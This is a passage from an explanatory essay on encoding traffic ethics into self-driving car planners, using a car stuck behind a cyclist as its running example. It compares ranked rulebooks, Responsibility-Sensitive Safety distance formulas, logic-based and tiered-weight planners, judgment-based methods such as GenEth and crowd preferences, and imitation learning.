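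Censi and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a Renault Zoe test car that had to get past a stationary vehicle. With lane-keeping ranked above clearance, the car stayed in its lane and passed closer than the clearance rule allowed. With the ranking reversed, it crossed the lane boundary and left enough room.

### Gaps in the ranking

A rulebook doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. If a designer puts the clearance rule at the top but doesn't rank the line rule against the progress rule, following and crossing both beat squeezing past. Those two trajectories are incomparable with each other, because they do equally well on clearance, but following does better on the line rule and crossing does better on progress.

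Censi and colleagues consider this an advantage, since regulators can fix the priorities they care about and leave the rest to manufacturers. That is sensible for details such as how gently the car pulls away from a kerb. But a gap can also cover an important choice, as it does here, and then somebody has to fill it before the car can drive. Censi and colleagues describe three operations for filling gaps.

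Priority refinement adds a ranking between two rules. For example, if the designer ranks not crossing the lane line above making progress, the car stays behind the vehicle ahead. With the opposite ranking, it crosses the line to pass.

Rule aggregation combines rules of equal rank into one score, for example by adding them with positive weights. A designer might rank the line and progress equally, with one penalty point per second over the line and two per minute of delay. Crossing then scores 4.3 and following scores 10, so the car crosses. At half a point per minute of delay, following scores 2.5, so the car follows. Weighted sums therefore reappear within a single rank. As *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out, the usual weighted planner is a rulebook whose rules are all equally important, and a strict ranking is a rulebook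 with no gaps or ties.

Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the others, where it can only break ties.

Censi and colleagues prove that all three operations preserve every strict preference already in the rulebook. A country could therefore start from an international rulebook and add its own rules without undoing the shared ones. The guarantee is less useful for concerns that people recognise late. Suppose a city learns that cyclists feel threatened by cars that follow them closely for several minutes. If its engineers add a rule about this at the bottom, the rule matters only when trajectories tie on every other rule. If they add it higher up, the guarantee no longer holds and they have to recheck the car's earlier behaviour.

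### Who sets the order, and on what grounds

In 2019 nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering every rule in Massachusetts or Singapore, including minor ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups. They put human safety at the top and considered the order of the other groups open to discussion. They argued that national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability after an informed public debate, and that manufacturers could settle the rest.

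Public debate can't settle the full ranking, since even 15 rules can be ordered in more than a trillion ways. It could settle the principles behind a ranking, or which rule takes priority in a few important pairs. Researchers have also tried fitting rankings to people's judgments about particular cases.

Some pairs of rules are fairly easy to rank. Clearance protects a vulnerable cyclist from injury, while progress saves a passenger some time, so putting progress first is hard to defend. The double-line rule is harder to rank because crossing the line endangers people only if someone might be coming. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) notes that a rule can also score comfort or a user's preferences. If a passenger could give her own preference for speed a higher priority, she would be making a decision on the cyclist's behalf.

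Liability is a more doubtful basis for a ranking. In another of Censi and colleagues' experiments, the planner registered two vehicles that had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 metres to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane because that path gave it more room to brake and reduced the impact speed. When the rulebook gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

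Under the ranking by fault, the car chooses a harder crash over one that would be its fault. This has some merit, since the driver in the opposite lane has done nothing wrong. But a manufacturer would also like the ranking for its effect on lawsuits, which is a good reason not to let manufacturers make the decision.

### Reasonable care as a formula

A rule about fault needs a standard of careful driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, tried to write one down in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, starts from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts have worked out what "reasonable" means by ruling on past accidents, so the model's source is bottom-up even though the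 result is a set of equations.

The model formalises five common-sense rules:

1. Don't hit someone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

To formalise the rule about hitting someone from behind, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a bad case. The car in front brakes hard. The car behind keeps accelerating until it responds, and then brakes only moderately. The safe distance is the smallest gap that still prevents a collision:

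$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{own}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{lead}}} \right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, $a_{\text{accel}}$ is its maximum acceleration during that time, $a_{\text{own}}$ is its minimum braking afterward, and $a_{\text{lead}}$ is the front car's maximum braking. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

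Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it starts braking, reaching 21 m/s, and another 55.1 metres while it brakes. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres, which a car travelling at 20 m/s covers in about two seconds.

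Most of these inputs are assumptions about how people and cars behave, and the gap depends heavily on them.

| Assumption changed | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 32.0 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m |
| Response takes 1.5 seconds | 73.4 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

If the gap becomes unsafe, for example when another car merges into it, the rear car must respond within $\rho$ and then brake at $a_{\text{own}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than $a_{\text{lead}}$. The proof uses induction to show that each dangerous period starts from a safe gap and that the response ends it without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeated the proof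 for this front-to-back direction in a theorem prover, a program that checks each logical step, and extended the guarantee to code for simulated cars.

The proof doesn't cover a front car that brakes at 10 m/s². In the example, that would take a gap of 45.4 metres, five metres more than the car keeps. Setting $a_{\text{lead}}$ at 8 m/s² therefore exposes the people in both cars to a small risk so that the gap is short enough for traffic to flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set the values, which can differ for wet roads, or for robots and human drivers. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates the model into a logic of obligations and permissions, likewise treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as depending on what a society accepts. Engineers have since written a standard about such assumptions, IEEE 2846-2022.

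Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof because counting accidents would require too much driving. They estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving and think the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take around 30 billion miles, and in principle any change to the planning software would mean starting again. Their proof avoids this problem for the car's decisions, but it assumes that the sensors measure the gap correctly.

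The model also supplies a safe distance from oncoming cars, which the cyclist's three rules lacked. Because those rules ranked progress above the line, the car would cross it on a blind bend. A second formula from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gives the distance that two cars facing each other need to stop. If both travel at 50 km/h, with the response time and acceleration used above, and the car on the wrong side brakes at 4 m/s² and the oncoming one at 3 m/s², the distance is 79 metres. Passing the cyclist uses up another 120 metres, so the car needs about 200 metres of visibly empty road when it starts in order to finish the pass with a safe gap remaining.

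A designer can rank this requirement above the rules on clearance, progress and not crossing the line, in that order. If the car can see 250 metres ahead, it crosses the line. If it can see only 150 metres, crossing would break the top rule and squeezing past without crossing would break the clearance rule, so the car follows. The ranking is the same in both cases, but whether the car crosses the line depends on how far it can see.

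### From legal text to a working planner

Every phrase in a highway code, such as "safe distance", has to become a formula before a planner can score it. Researchers often write these formulas in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds always, eventually, or until something else happens. For example, in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) define staying in lane as being inside both lane boundaries at every moment, and making progress as having got far enough at some moment. Signal temporal logic, a version of this notation, also measures by how much a trajectory meets or misses each statement, and a rulebook can use the shortfall as its score.

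Translating traffic rules into logic also requires choices about how to score violations. If the score for lane-keeping is the greatest distance over the boundary, a car that strays a metre gets the same score whether it comes back or stays there. Halder and colleagues therefore combine distance with duration, which requires deciding how to weight the two. They also cite user studies that cast doubt on how well people can read such formulas. If regulators can't read them, writing the law in logic improves predictability less than engineers might hope.

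*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) presents a planner that works with ranked rules and realistic vehicle dynamics. The planner first tries to satisfy every rule. If it can't, it relaxes the lowest-ranked group, then the next, and so on through the combinations until it finds a trajectory the car can drive. The paper also uses the planner to evaluate existing trajectories. A trajectory fails if the planner finds an alternative that violates the ranking less.

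The scoring formulas contain ethical choices that are easy to miss. For clearance from pedestrians, the planner takes each person's worst shortfall, squares it, averages the squares over everyone present and takes the square root. Cutting into one person's space by 60 centimetres scores the same as cutting into the space of four people by 30 centimetres each. A designer who cared only about the worst-treated pedestrian would need a different formula, even if the rules were ranked in the same order.

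Xiao and colleagues tested eight rules in three simulated street scenes. In one, the car couldn't keep its distance from both a parked and a moving vehicle at normal speed, so it broke the lowest-priority rule, the minimum speed limit. A hand-drawn trajectory also broke only that rule, but its violation score was 0.682, compared with 0.539 for the planner's trajectory, and it failed.

In another scene, a pedestrian had just got out of a parked car. The planner could satisfy every rule except minimum speed by stopping behind the parked car, so that was the right answer according to the ranking. Xiao and colleagues remarked that this might not be desirable, relaxed the lane-keeping and comfort rules too, and got a trajectory that went around the parked car. As with the cyclist, ranking progress last made the self-driving car wait, but here the designers overrode their own ranking when they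 saw the result. This suggests testing rankings in street scenes, where such a fault is much easier to see than in a list of rules.

### A centimetre against five minutes

The same scene illustrates the main objection to strict priority, which is that a trivial gain on a high rule can outweigh a large loss on a lower one. A hand-drawn trajectory kept to the minimum speed but violated the rule on clearance from moving vehicles with a score of 0.01 and the lane-keeping rule with a score of 0.025. The planner's alternative eliminated the clearance violation but had a violation score of 0.742 on minimum speed. The hand-drawn trajectory still failed, because clearance ranks higher. Xiao and colleagues acknowledged that their test would reject a trajectory even when the alternative was only slightly better, and suggested adding a "provisional pass".

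Halder and colleagues illustrate the objection with pairs of scores, where the first number is the score on the higher rule, the second is the score on the lower rule, and smaller is better. Strict priority ranks (3.005, 100) above (3.006, 2), though the difference on the higher rule is negligible. Similarly, suppose a wider stretch of lane lets the car pass the cyclist with 1.49 metres of clearance and without touching the line. If the clearance rule ranks highest, the car stays behind the cyclist for five minutes because the gap is one centimetre too small.

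Thresholds remove part of the problem. The clearance rule scores zero once the gap reaches 1.5 metres, so the car never waits five minutes to widen the gap from 1.6 metres to 2, although a car that could leave only 1.49 metres still has to wait. The choice of 1.5 metres determines how much room the cyclist gets and how often the passenger waits. The problem would be far worse if the top rule had no threshold. Driving slower past a parked van almost always lowers the risk to pedestrians a little, so if the top rule scored that risk directly, the progress rule would hardly ever affect the car's speed.

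Halder and colleagues sort violations into bands and compare only the bands. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h or 1 km/h might fall in the same band, while 10 km/h falls in a worse one. In their example, a car meets a broken-down vehicle, and collision avoidance ranks first, progress second and lane-keeping third. Passing the vehicle and returning to the lane puts the car in bands 0, 1 and 1. Staying in the lane with little progress gives 0, 5 and 0, and a collision gives 1, 4 and 0. These bands can be written as 011, 050 and 140 and compared as ordinary numbers. Their planner does something similar with binary digits, so standard software that minimises a single number can follow the ranking.

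Bands stop tiny differences from determining the choice in most cases, but they don't always preserve the original order. When two trajectories fall in the same band on a high rule, a lower rule determines the choice, which may be the trajectory that was slightly worse on the high rule. This is usually intended, but the effect at the edge of a band is harder to defend. If a band ends at a shortfall of 10 centimetres, the two-millimetre difference between 9.9 and 10.1 centimetres can again outweigh any delay.

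Another remedy is to replace strict ranks with very unequal weights. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026), from the truck company Torc Robotics, describes a planner that sorts rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. It squares each violation and multiplies it by $10^8$, $10^5$, $10^2$ or 1, in that order of tiers. Squaring leaves almost no penalty for very small violations, so a large enough benefit in a lower tier can outweigh them.

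In Halder and colleagues' example, if the two rules are in neighbouring tiers, their weights differ by a factor of 1,000. The tiny difference on the higher rule then adds about 6 penalty points and the difference on the lower rule adds nearly 10,000, so the planner makes the sensible choice, (3.006, 2). If the rules are in the top and bottom tiers, the difference on the higher rule adds about 600,000 points, and the planner makes the same choice as under strict priority. Someone therefore has to decide how far apart to set the weights, and so how to trade one rule against another, which a ranking was supposed to make unnecessary. Halder and colleagues warn that good weights vary with the scenario and are easy to misread. Under strict ranking, no amount of saved time can justify breaking a safety rule, a protection that no set of finite weights can offer.

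Hajieghrary and colleagues tested their planner in simulation on 150 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, choosing mostly complicated ones. They scored it on 25 rules and compared it with a replay of the human driver's actions. On the 16 safety and regulatory rules that don't reward resemblance to the human, the planner complied 93.6% of the time and the human 93.7%. Two simpler planners complied 91.8% and 91.5% of the time. The planner kept a longer following distance than the human and did about as well on passing distance to cyclists. It scored 2.3 percentage points lower on speed limits and 2.1 points lower on staying on the drivable surface, mainly in the hardest scenes.

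They then gave all four tiers the same weight, and the average shortfall against the human grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. Making all the weights equally large increased it to 1.03. This suggests that the order of the tiers helps, and that heavier penalties alone don't. The evidence is modest, since the tiered planner's 95% confidence interval runs from a shortfall of 1.07 points to an advantage of 0.52, which includes the 0.91-point shortfall without tiers.

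The simulator also gave the planner perfect information about its surroundings. The compliance figures include moments when a rule didn't apply, so rules that rarely apply get high scores almost automatically. Twelve of the 25 rules, including stopping at stop signs and yielding at crosswalks, have no term of their own in the planner. Good results on those rules may be due more to the scenes tested than to the ranking.

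## Rules drawn from judgments about particular traffic cases

A designer can collect people's judgments about particular traffic cases, look for a rule that fits them, and apply it to cases nobody has judged. The approach is bottom-up even when it produces a written rule, because the rule is drawn from the judgments. Many more people could watch two videos of a car passing a cyclist and say which they preferred than could say where a rule about passing distance belongs in a list of 15 driving rules.

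### From verdicts to a principle

In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson describe a program that derives a principle from particular cases through a dialogue with ethicists. For each case, the ethicists name the ethically relevant features, score how far each possible action satisfies or violates the duty tied to each feature, and decide which action is right. The program then uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical conditions a person can read. It searches for a principle that is complete (it covers every verdict) and consistent (it never favours an action the ethicists rejected).

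This invented example has two duties, keeping the cyclist safe and saving the passenger's time, each scored from −2 to 2. Judges have settled three cases. The last two columns give the preferred action's score minus the rejected action's score.

| Case | Preferred action | Safety | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wide pass possible on a long clear road | Pass | 0 | +2 |
| 2. Only a very close pass possible | Follow | +3 | −2 |
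| 3. Pass slightly closer than ideal, long delay otherwise | Pass | −1 | +4 |

The program might first look for one pair of minimum scores that an action must reach to be preferred. To cover all three verdicts, the minimums would have to be −1 for safety and −2 for time. But reversing the first verdict gives 0 and −2, which also meets those minimums, so the principle would recommend both passing and following on the clear road. The program therefore needs two conditions joined by "or":

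*Prefer an action if it is at least 2 points better for safety, or if it is at most 1 point worse for safety and at least 2 points better for time.*

This principle covers the three verdicts and none of their opposites, but "at least 3 points better for safety" would fit them just as well as "at least 2". The choice matters when passing is 2 points worse for safety and 4 points better for time. The car follows if the minimum is 2, but if it is 3, the principle doesn't cover the case and the designer has to go back to the judges.

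A few verdicts can be enough when the problem is small. Anderson, Anderson and Armen built an earlier medical system, MedEthEx, for a dilemma with three *prima facie* duties in 18 possible combinations. Four training cases produced a principle that covered the rest. Driving is harder because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of duties. In the invented example, each difference can range from −4 to 4, which gives 81 combinations for two duties and 531,441 for six.

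Ethicists gave the same answer as the GenEth program on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. Anderson and Anderson expect ethicists to agree in many areas where machines will work, including assisted driving, in which a person drives and the software has to decide when to step in. *GenEth* argues that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat each other. This is plausible for a robot that looks after one patient, but a car behind a cyclist can often treat one person better only by treating another worse. Deciding how the car should behave therefore also means deciding how a passenger should treat a cyclist.

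### Driver, deed and outcome

Anderson and Anderson rely on ethicists to name the relevant features, whereas moral psychologists have tried to find out which features affect people's judgments. According to the Agent-Deed-Consequences model, people judge an event by the agent's character and intentions, whether the action followed the rules, and the outcome. In *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević (2023) recommended the model for research on self-driving cars because crash dilemmas present conflicts between rules and outcomes but leave out character.

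A car has no character in the ordinary sense, but Cecchini and colleagues give two reasons for including character. People may see a car's driving style as careful or aggressive and trust the car accordingly. A self-driving car may also need to judge other drivers, for example to tell a distracted driver from one who means harm. The car could use their driving style, their accident history, or signals that identify an ambulance or a stolen car. Collecting such evidence can invade people's privacy, and the evidence can mislead, since someone weaving through traffic may be rushing to a hospital.

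Cecchini and colleagues built six everyday scenarios in virtual reality. Each has eight versions, one for every combination of good or bad agent, deed and outcome. In one scenario, a driver who has been helping or harming other road users approaches a stop sign, stops or fails to stop, and then collides with a truck or gets to work on time. The researchers spent a year piloting the scenarios on 125 people, mostly students, to make sure viewers understood them. The 2023 paper is a proposal and reports no moral judgments.

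The stop-sign scenario also has a flaw that would make its results hard to interpret. The bad driver runs the sign out of negligence, while the good driver runs it because an animal has forced the car to swerve. If viewers judged the good driver more kindly, the animal might be the reason.

*Morality on the road* (2025) reports the first results for traffic. The researchers surveyed philosophers with at least a master's degree, recruited through a mailing list and North American philosophy departments. They analysed 274 of the 306 complete responses, excluding those from participants who gave the same answer throughout. Each participant read one version of each of two stories and rated how acceptable the driver's conduct was, from 1 to 10. In one story, a caring or abusive parent is late driving a child to school and comes to a yellow light. The parent stops or speeds up, and the child either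 arrives on time or misses school after a minor crash.

| Average rating | Speeds up | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive parent | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Caring parent | 4.6 | 7.8 |

Character, conduct and outcome all affected the ratings, and they reinforced each other. Stopping at the light raised the average rating by 1.8 points for the abusive parent and 3.2 points for the caring one. A good outcome added 2.1 points for a good driver but only 0.8 for a bad one.

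The researchers also grouped the philosophers by whether they leaned towards virtue ethics, duty-based ethics or utilitarianism. These leanings made no detectable difference to how much character, conduct or outcome affected their ratings. The researchers take this as a sign that people with rival theories could agree on how cars should behave. If they are right, designers who start from cases can avoid much of the disagreement that top-down approaches face. But only 37 participants were in the duty-based group, fewer than five for each version of a story, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

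In the other story, a man drives his disabled mother's cat to an animal hospital. The analysis explained only about 8% of the variation in ratings for this story, which was not statistically significant, compared with about half for the school run. The researchers suspect that the cat story was badly designed. The model may also fit some traffic judgments and not others, but two stories are too few to tell.

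A planner could use only part of these findings. People tend to judge the same risky decision more harshly when it ends badly (known as moral luck), but a planner has to act before anyone knows the outcome. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. Character is no easier to use, since a car shouldn't treat a yellow light differently because its passenger is a bad parent. Ordinary planners already score the remaining two factors, conformity to rules and expected outcome.

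### Choosing between two drives

Asking people to compare trajectories avoids many of these problems, because they judge the same options the planner has to choose between. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) collected 92 traffic scenarios, each with several ways for a car to drive through it. Multiple annotators then said which of two drives they preferred. Helou and colleagues used the answers to compare a rulebook with several interpretable machine-learning models. They had written the rulebook by hand, independently of the dataset, so the comparison tested whether its priorities matched the annotators'.

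Such answers can correct a ranking of rules, as the three options for getting past the cyclist show. A rulebook that puts clearance first, the line second and progress last ranks following the cyclist above crossing the line, and both above squeezing past. If most annotators agree that squeezing past is worst but prefer crossing to following, the rulebook matches their judgments on two of the three comparisons. Swapping the line and progress rules corrects the third.

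Helou and colleagues found that the models could predict the annotators' preferences accurately from how badly each drive broke a set of driving rules, and that the handwritten rulebook didn't perform much worse. This is encouraging for written rules, since the models had learned from the annotators' answers and the rulebook hadn't. However, the evidence covers a limited range of driving conditions. The value of agreeing with annotators also depends on how good their judgment is. Someone who never cycles, for example, may not see much wrong with a close pass.

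### Eighteen experts and one cyclist

Suryana and colleagues asked directly for reasons, which a preference between two drives doesn't reveal. They contacted 35 specialists and interviewed the 18 who agreed, 12 from universities and six from industry. Before presenting the cyclist scenario, the researchers asked what a self-driving car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and they sorted the answers into 13 categories. Some are familiar, such as safety, obeying the law, fairness, efficiency, comfort and the environment. Others include adapting to local customs, behaving in ways that other road users see as courteous, and giving a driver enough warning before handing back control.

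The researchers then showed a video of the car behind the cyclist and asked what would happen next and why. Experts who expected the car to stay behind mostly cited the law and safety. Several others expected the person inside to lose patience, take control and overtake.

Some experts went beyond prediction and said what the car *should* do. Only one, the group's specialist in law, said it should follow the cyclist. Several said it should overtake even if it had to cross the double line. They argued that following disrupts traffic, frustrates passengers and can make a cyclist nervous.

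One expert favoured following the cyclist because overtaking is risky, while another favoured overtaking because disrupting traffic also creates risks. Part of the disagreement was about facts. One expert said that British law lets drivers overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph, and so saw no conflict with the law. The study also describes one expert as believing in strict rule-following but wanting the car to overtake. This may be a mistake, but people do sometimes defend a rule in general and want an exception in a particular case.

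Suryana and colleagues propose three guidelines based on the interviews. Safety always comes first. If strictly obeying the law would interfere with comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, the car should do what is practical, provided that safety is "fully maintained". Otherwise it should obey the law, with only carefully limited exceptions.

The safety condition is too strict to apply literally because, as one expert remarked, a car that had to avoid all risk might never move. The support for bending the law also comes from the experts who said, without being asked, what should happen, since the questions about the video asked only for predictions.

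### Turning reasons into scores

The interviews were based on the idea that a car should track human reasons. This is one condition in a theory of meaningful human control that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published in 2018, after a debate about automated weapons. A system meets the condition if its behaviour responds to the reasons of the people it affects and those responsible for it. Suryana and colleagues define a reason as something that justifies an action, such as danger to a cyclist, and distinguish it from a motive.

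Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, turn this idea into a score for trajectories. They give three people one reason each. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, a driver wants to save time, and a cyclist wants plenty of room and doesn't want a car close behind for long. At each moment, a formula rates how well the car satisfies each person, from 0 to 1, and the program averages the ratings over the trajectory. The total is

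$$S(T) = B(w)\sum_{i} w_i F_i(T)$$

Here $F_i(T)$ is person $i$'s average rating of trajectory $T$, and $w_i$ is that person's weight. The factor $B(w)$ is 1 when the weights are equal, shrinks as they become less equal, and is 0 if anyone's weight is 0.

The researchers compared four trajectories for a car behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and following the cyclist scored lowest. Small changes in the weights could change which trajectory scored highest.

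It is odd that a close pass scores best under a method that is supposed to respect the cyclist's reasons, but the formulas help to explain why. The cyclist's rating starts to fall when the car comes within a threshold distance, and each metre closer multiplies it by about 0.82. With a threshold of eight metres, which the same team uses in a companion paper, the rating is 0.22 when the car is half a metre away and 0.27 when it is 1.5 metres away. The policymaker's rating falls at the same rate for each metre over the line, but it starts from 1, so going from one metre over to two lowers it from 0.82 to 0.67. With equal weights, giving the cyclist an extra metre therefore lowers the overall score, because the policymaker's rating falls about three times as much as the cyclist's rises. The method also averages ratings over the whole trajectory, so a frightening second beside the cyclist has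 little effect on the score.

The factor $B$ has no effect on which trajectory wins as long as everyone has some weight, although it looks like protection for whoever has the least. It depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number. If the driver has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, the formula gives a $B$ of about 0.40 (the paper prints 0.487), which shrinks all four scores but keeps their order. $B$ could help a designer compare sets of weights, but it won't stop a car from favouring the driver once those weights are set.

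The companion paper, *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), uses similar ratings while the car drives. A supervisor program monitors them and triggers a new plan when any of them falls below 0.7. Without the supervisor, a simulated car followed the cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the supervisor, the driver's rating triggered a new plan after 11.5 seconds, and the car overtook through the opposite lane and arrived after 18 seconds.

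The supervisor can detect a conflict but can't resolve it. With the eight-metre threshold, the cyclist's rating is below 0.7 whenever the car is within about 6.2 metres, so overtaking on an ordinary two-lane road would breach the cyclist's limit too. Suryana and colleagues leave the choice between conflicting reasons to future work. The driver's rating is also a questionable measure of reasons, because it starts to fall after ten seconds close behind the cyclist to represent growing impatience. Impatience may explain why a driver overtakes, but under the interview study's definition, such a motive doesn't by itself count as a reason to cross a line painted for safety.

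### Judging a story and driving a car

Everyday stories are more realistic than crash dilemmas, but people's answers to them may still differ from their judgments on the road. Cecchini and colleagues distinguish whether an experiment resembles everyday life from whether participants take it seriously and whether it triggers the same mental processes as a real situation. A written story about a yellow light resembles everyday life, but it is less certain to meet the other two criteria. *Morality on the road* cites earlier research in which people gave more duty-based answers to written stories than in virtual reality. The written format may therefore have made obeying the light seem more important than it would have in a simulator.

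Cecchini and colleagues describe a preliminary simulator study by Grasso and others in which drivers under time pressure tended to hit a child who was crossing illegally rather than pedestrians on a pavement or workers in the opposite lane. When the drivers had time to think, their choices shifted sharply towards protecting the child.

People's judgments can differ from their actions and still be worth using. A self-driving car doesn't panic, and its designers have time to think, so the judgment people make calmly may be the better one to build in. *Morality on the road* adds that other road users and regulators will judge cars as observers, much as survey participants do. But observers are biased toward blaming the driver and underestimating the role of circumstances.

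Stories also tend to remove uncertainty. In the cyclist scenario, the opposite lane is stated to be empty, but a planner has only the data within its sensors' range and an estimate of how likely that data is to be wrong. Someone who approves of overtaking on an empty road hasn't said what chance of an oncoming car would be acceptable. A designer could get closer to an answer by asking about the same pass with 300, 200 and 150 metres of visible road.

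### When judges disagree

Anderson and Anderson want to base principles on a consensus among ethicists. This keeps contested judgments out of the car's programming, but the principles then have the least support in disputed cases, where designers most need help.

Designers could instead take a majority vote on each pair of options. This can fail even if every judge is perfectly consistent. Imagine three judges, each of whom ranks the rules about the cyclist differently:

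| Judge | Rules, highest priority first | Options, best first |
|---|---|---|
| A | Clearance, line, progress | Follow, cross, squeeze past |
| B | Progress, clearance, line | Cross, squeeze past, follow |
| C | Line, progress, clearance | Squeeze past, follow, cross |

Two of the three judges prefer following to crossing, two prefer crossing to squeezing past, and two prefer squeezing past to following. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so no rulebook can match them, although each judge's own rulebook is workable. Political theorists call this Condorcet's paradox, after the 18th-century French mathematician who described it.

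Even when majority preferences contain no cycles, the votes can be close. If ten annotators split six to four over a pair of drives, a car that follows the majority goes against four of them, and more training can't change that. It also matters who the four are, because they may be the only regular cyclists in the group and so know the most about close passes.

More specific questions can remove some disagreement. The expert who thought that overtaking was legal and those who thought it was illegal might have agreed if the interviewers had specified the country. But experts would still disagree about how much delay a cyclist's comfort justifies, or how strictly a car should obey a painted line, and collecting more judgments won't resolve that.

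### Who chooses the features

All these methods except a simple vote need a list of features, and the lists come partly from moral theory. The three components of the Agent-Deed-Consequences model correspond to virtue ethics, duty-based ethics and utilitarianism. MedEthEx used *prima facie* duties, an idea from moral philosophy. Suryana and colleagues sorted the interview answers with a framework from the theory of meaningful human control, although they also say their 13 categories emerged from the answers.

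Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, would object to any fixed list, because he thinks a feature's role depends on the situation and can reverse. He compares this to evidence. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, looking red is a reason to believe the thing is blue.

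The effect of staying behind the cyclist seems to reverse over time, since it protects her at first but may feel threatening after several minutes. The principle in the invented GenEth example can't represent this reversal, because a higher safety score always counts in an action's favour. The judges would have to score "follow" as good for safety early on and bad for safety later. They would then be making the difficult judgment when they assigned the scores, and a car on the road would need a rule for assigning them itself.

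Someone who believes in moral principles can reply that "staying behind" was too crude a feature. On this view, following too closely for too long is bad in every case. The Delft scores include a similar refinement, since the cyclist's rating falls faster once the car has been within eight metres for more than five seconds. Dancy could answer that the refined feature also has exceptions, such as when a car stays close behind a cyclist to shield her from a reckless driver. An engineer can stop refining the feature when the remaining exceptions are rare or harmless enough, even though the philosophical debate could continue indefinitely.

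Conflicting verdicts can help the designer decide when to keep adding features to her list. Suppose judges want the car to wait in a case with the same scores as the third case in the invented example, because this time the cyclist is a wobbling child. No principle based only on those scores can account for both verdicts, so the designer has to reject one of them or add a feature for how steadily the cyclist is riding. She can therefore use cases to correct the list even if the original came from theory.

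They can do so only if someone asks about the right cases and acts on the answers. The trajectory scores include a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist, but not the drivers waiting behind them, although some of the experts had mentioned those drivers in their interviews.

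## Norms learned from how people drive

Drivers regularly decide how to act around cyclists and pedestrians, and sensors on ordinary cars can record what they do. A designer can train a planner on these recordings without judges or a scored list of duties. A fleet can record far more situations than researchers could ask people about, but the recordings also include whatever the drivers did wrong.

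### Copying actions

The simplest kind of imitation learning, known as behaviour cloning, treats driving as prediction. Engineers divide the recordings into moments. For each moment $i$ they store the situation $s_i$, such as the camera images and the car's speed, and the action $a_i$ that the driver took next. A neural network reads the situation and assigns a probability to each possible action. During training, a program adjusts the network's internal numbers, written $\theta$, to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

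$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability the network assigns to the recorded action. Suppose 100 drivers come up behind the cyclist in scenes that look the same to the network. Sixty cross the double line, 30 follow and 10 squeeze past. The sum is largest when the network gives these options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The objective has no term for the cyclist's safety or the law, which matter only as far as they affected what the drivers did.

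### Working back to the weights

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to infer what the drivers cared about. The designer first chooses what to score, for example the risk, delay and line crossing in the weighted sum $J$ used earlier for the cyclist. A common version of the method assumes that drivers are more likely to take a trajectory the lower its cost. With weights $w$, the probability of trajectory $\tau$ is

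$$P_w(\tau) = \frac{e^{-J_w(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{-J_w(\tau')}}$$

where the sum covers every trajectory available in that scene. Training looks for the weights that make the recorded trajectories most likely:

$$\max_w \sum_i \log P_w(\tau_i)$$

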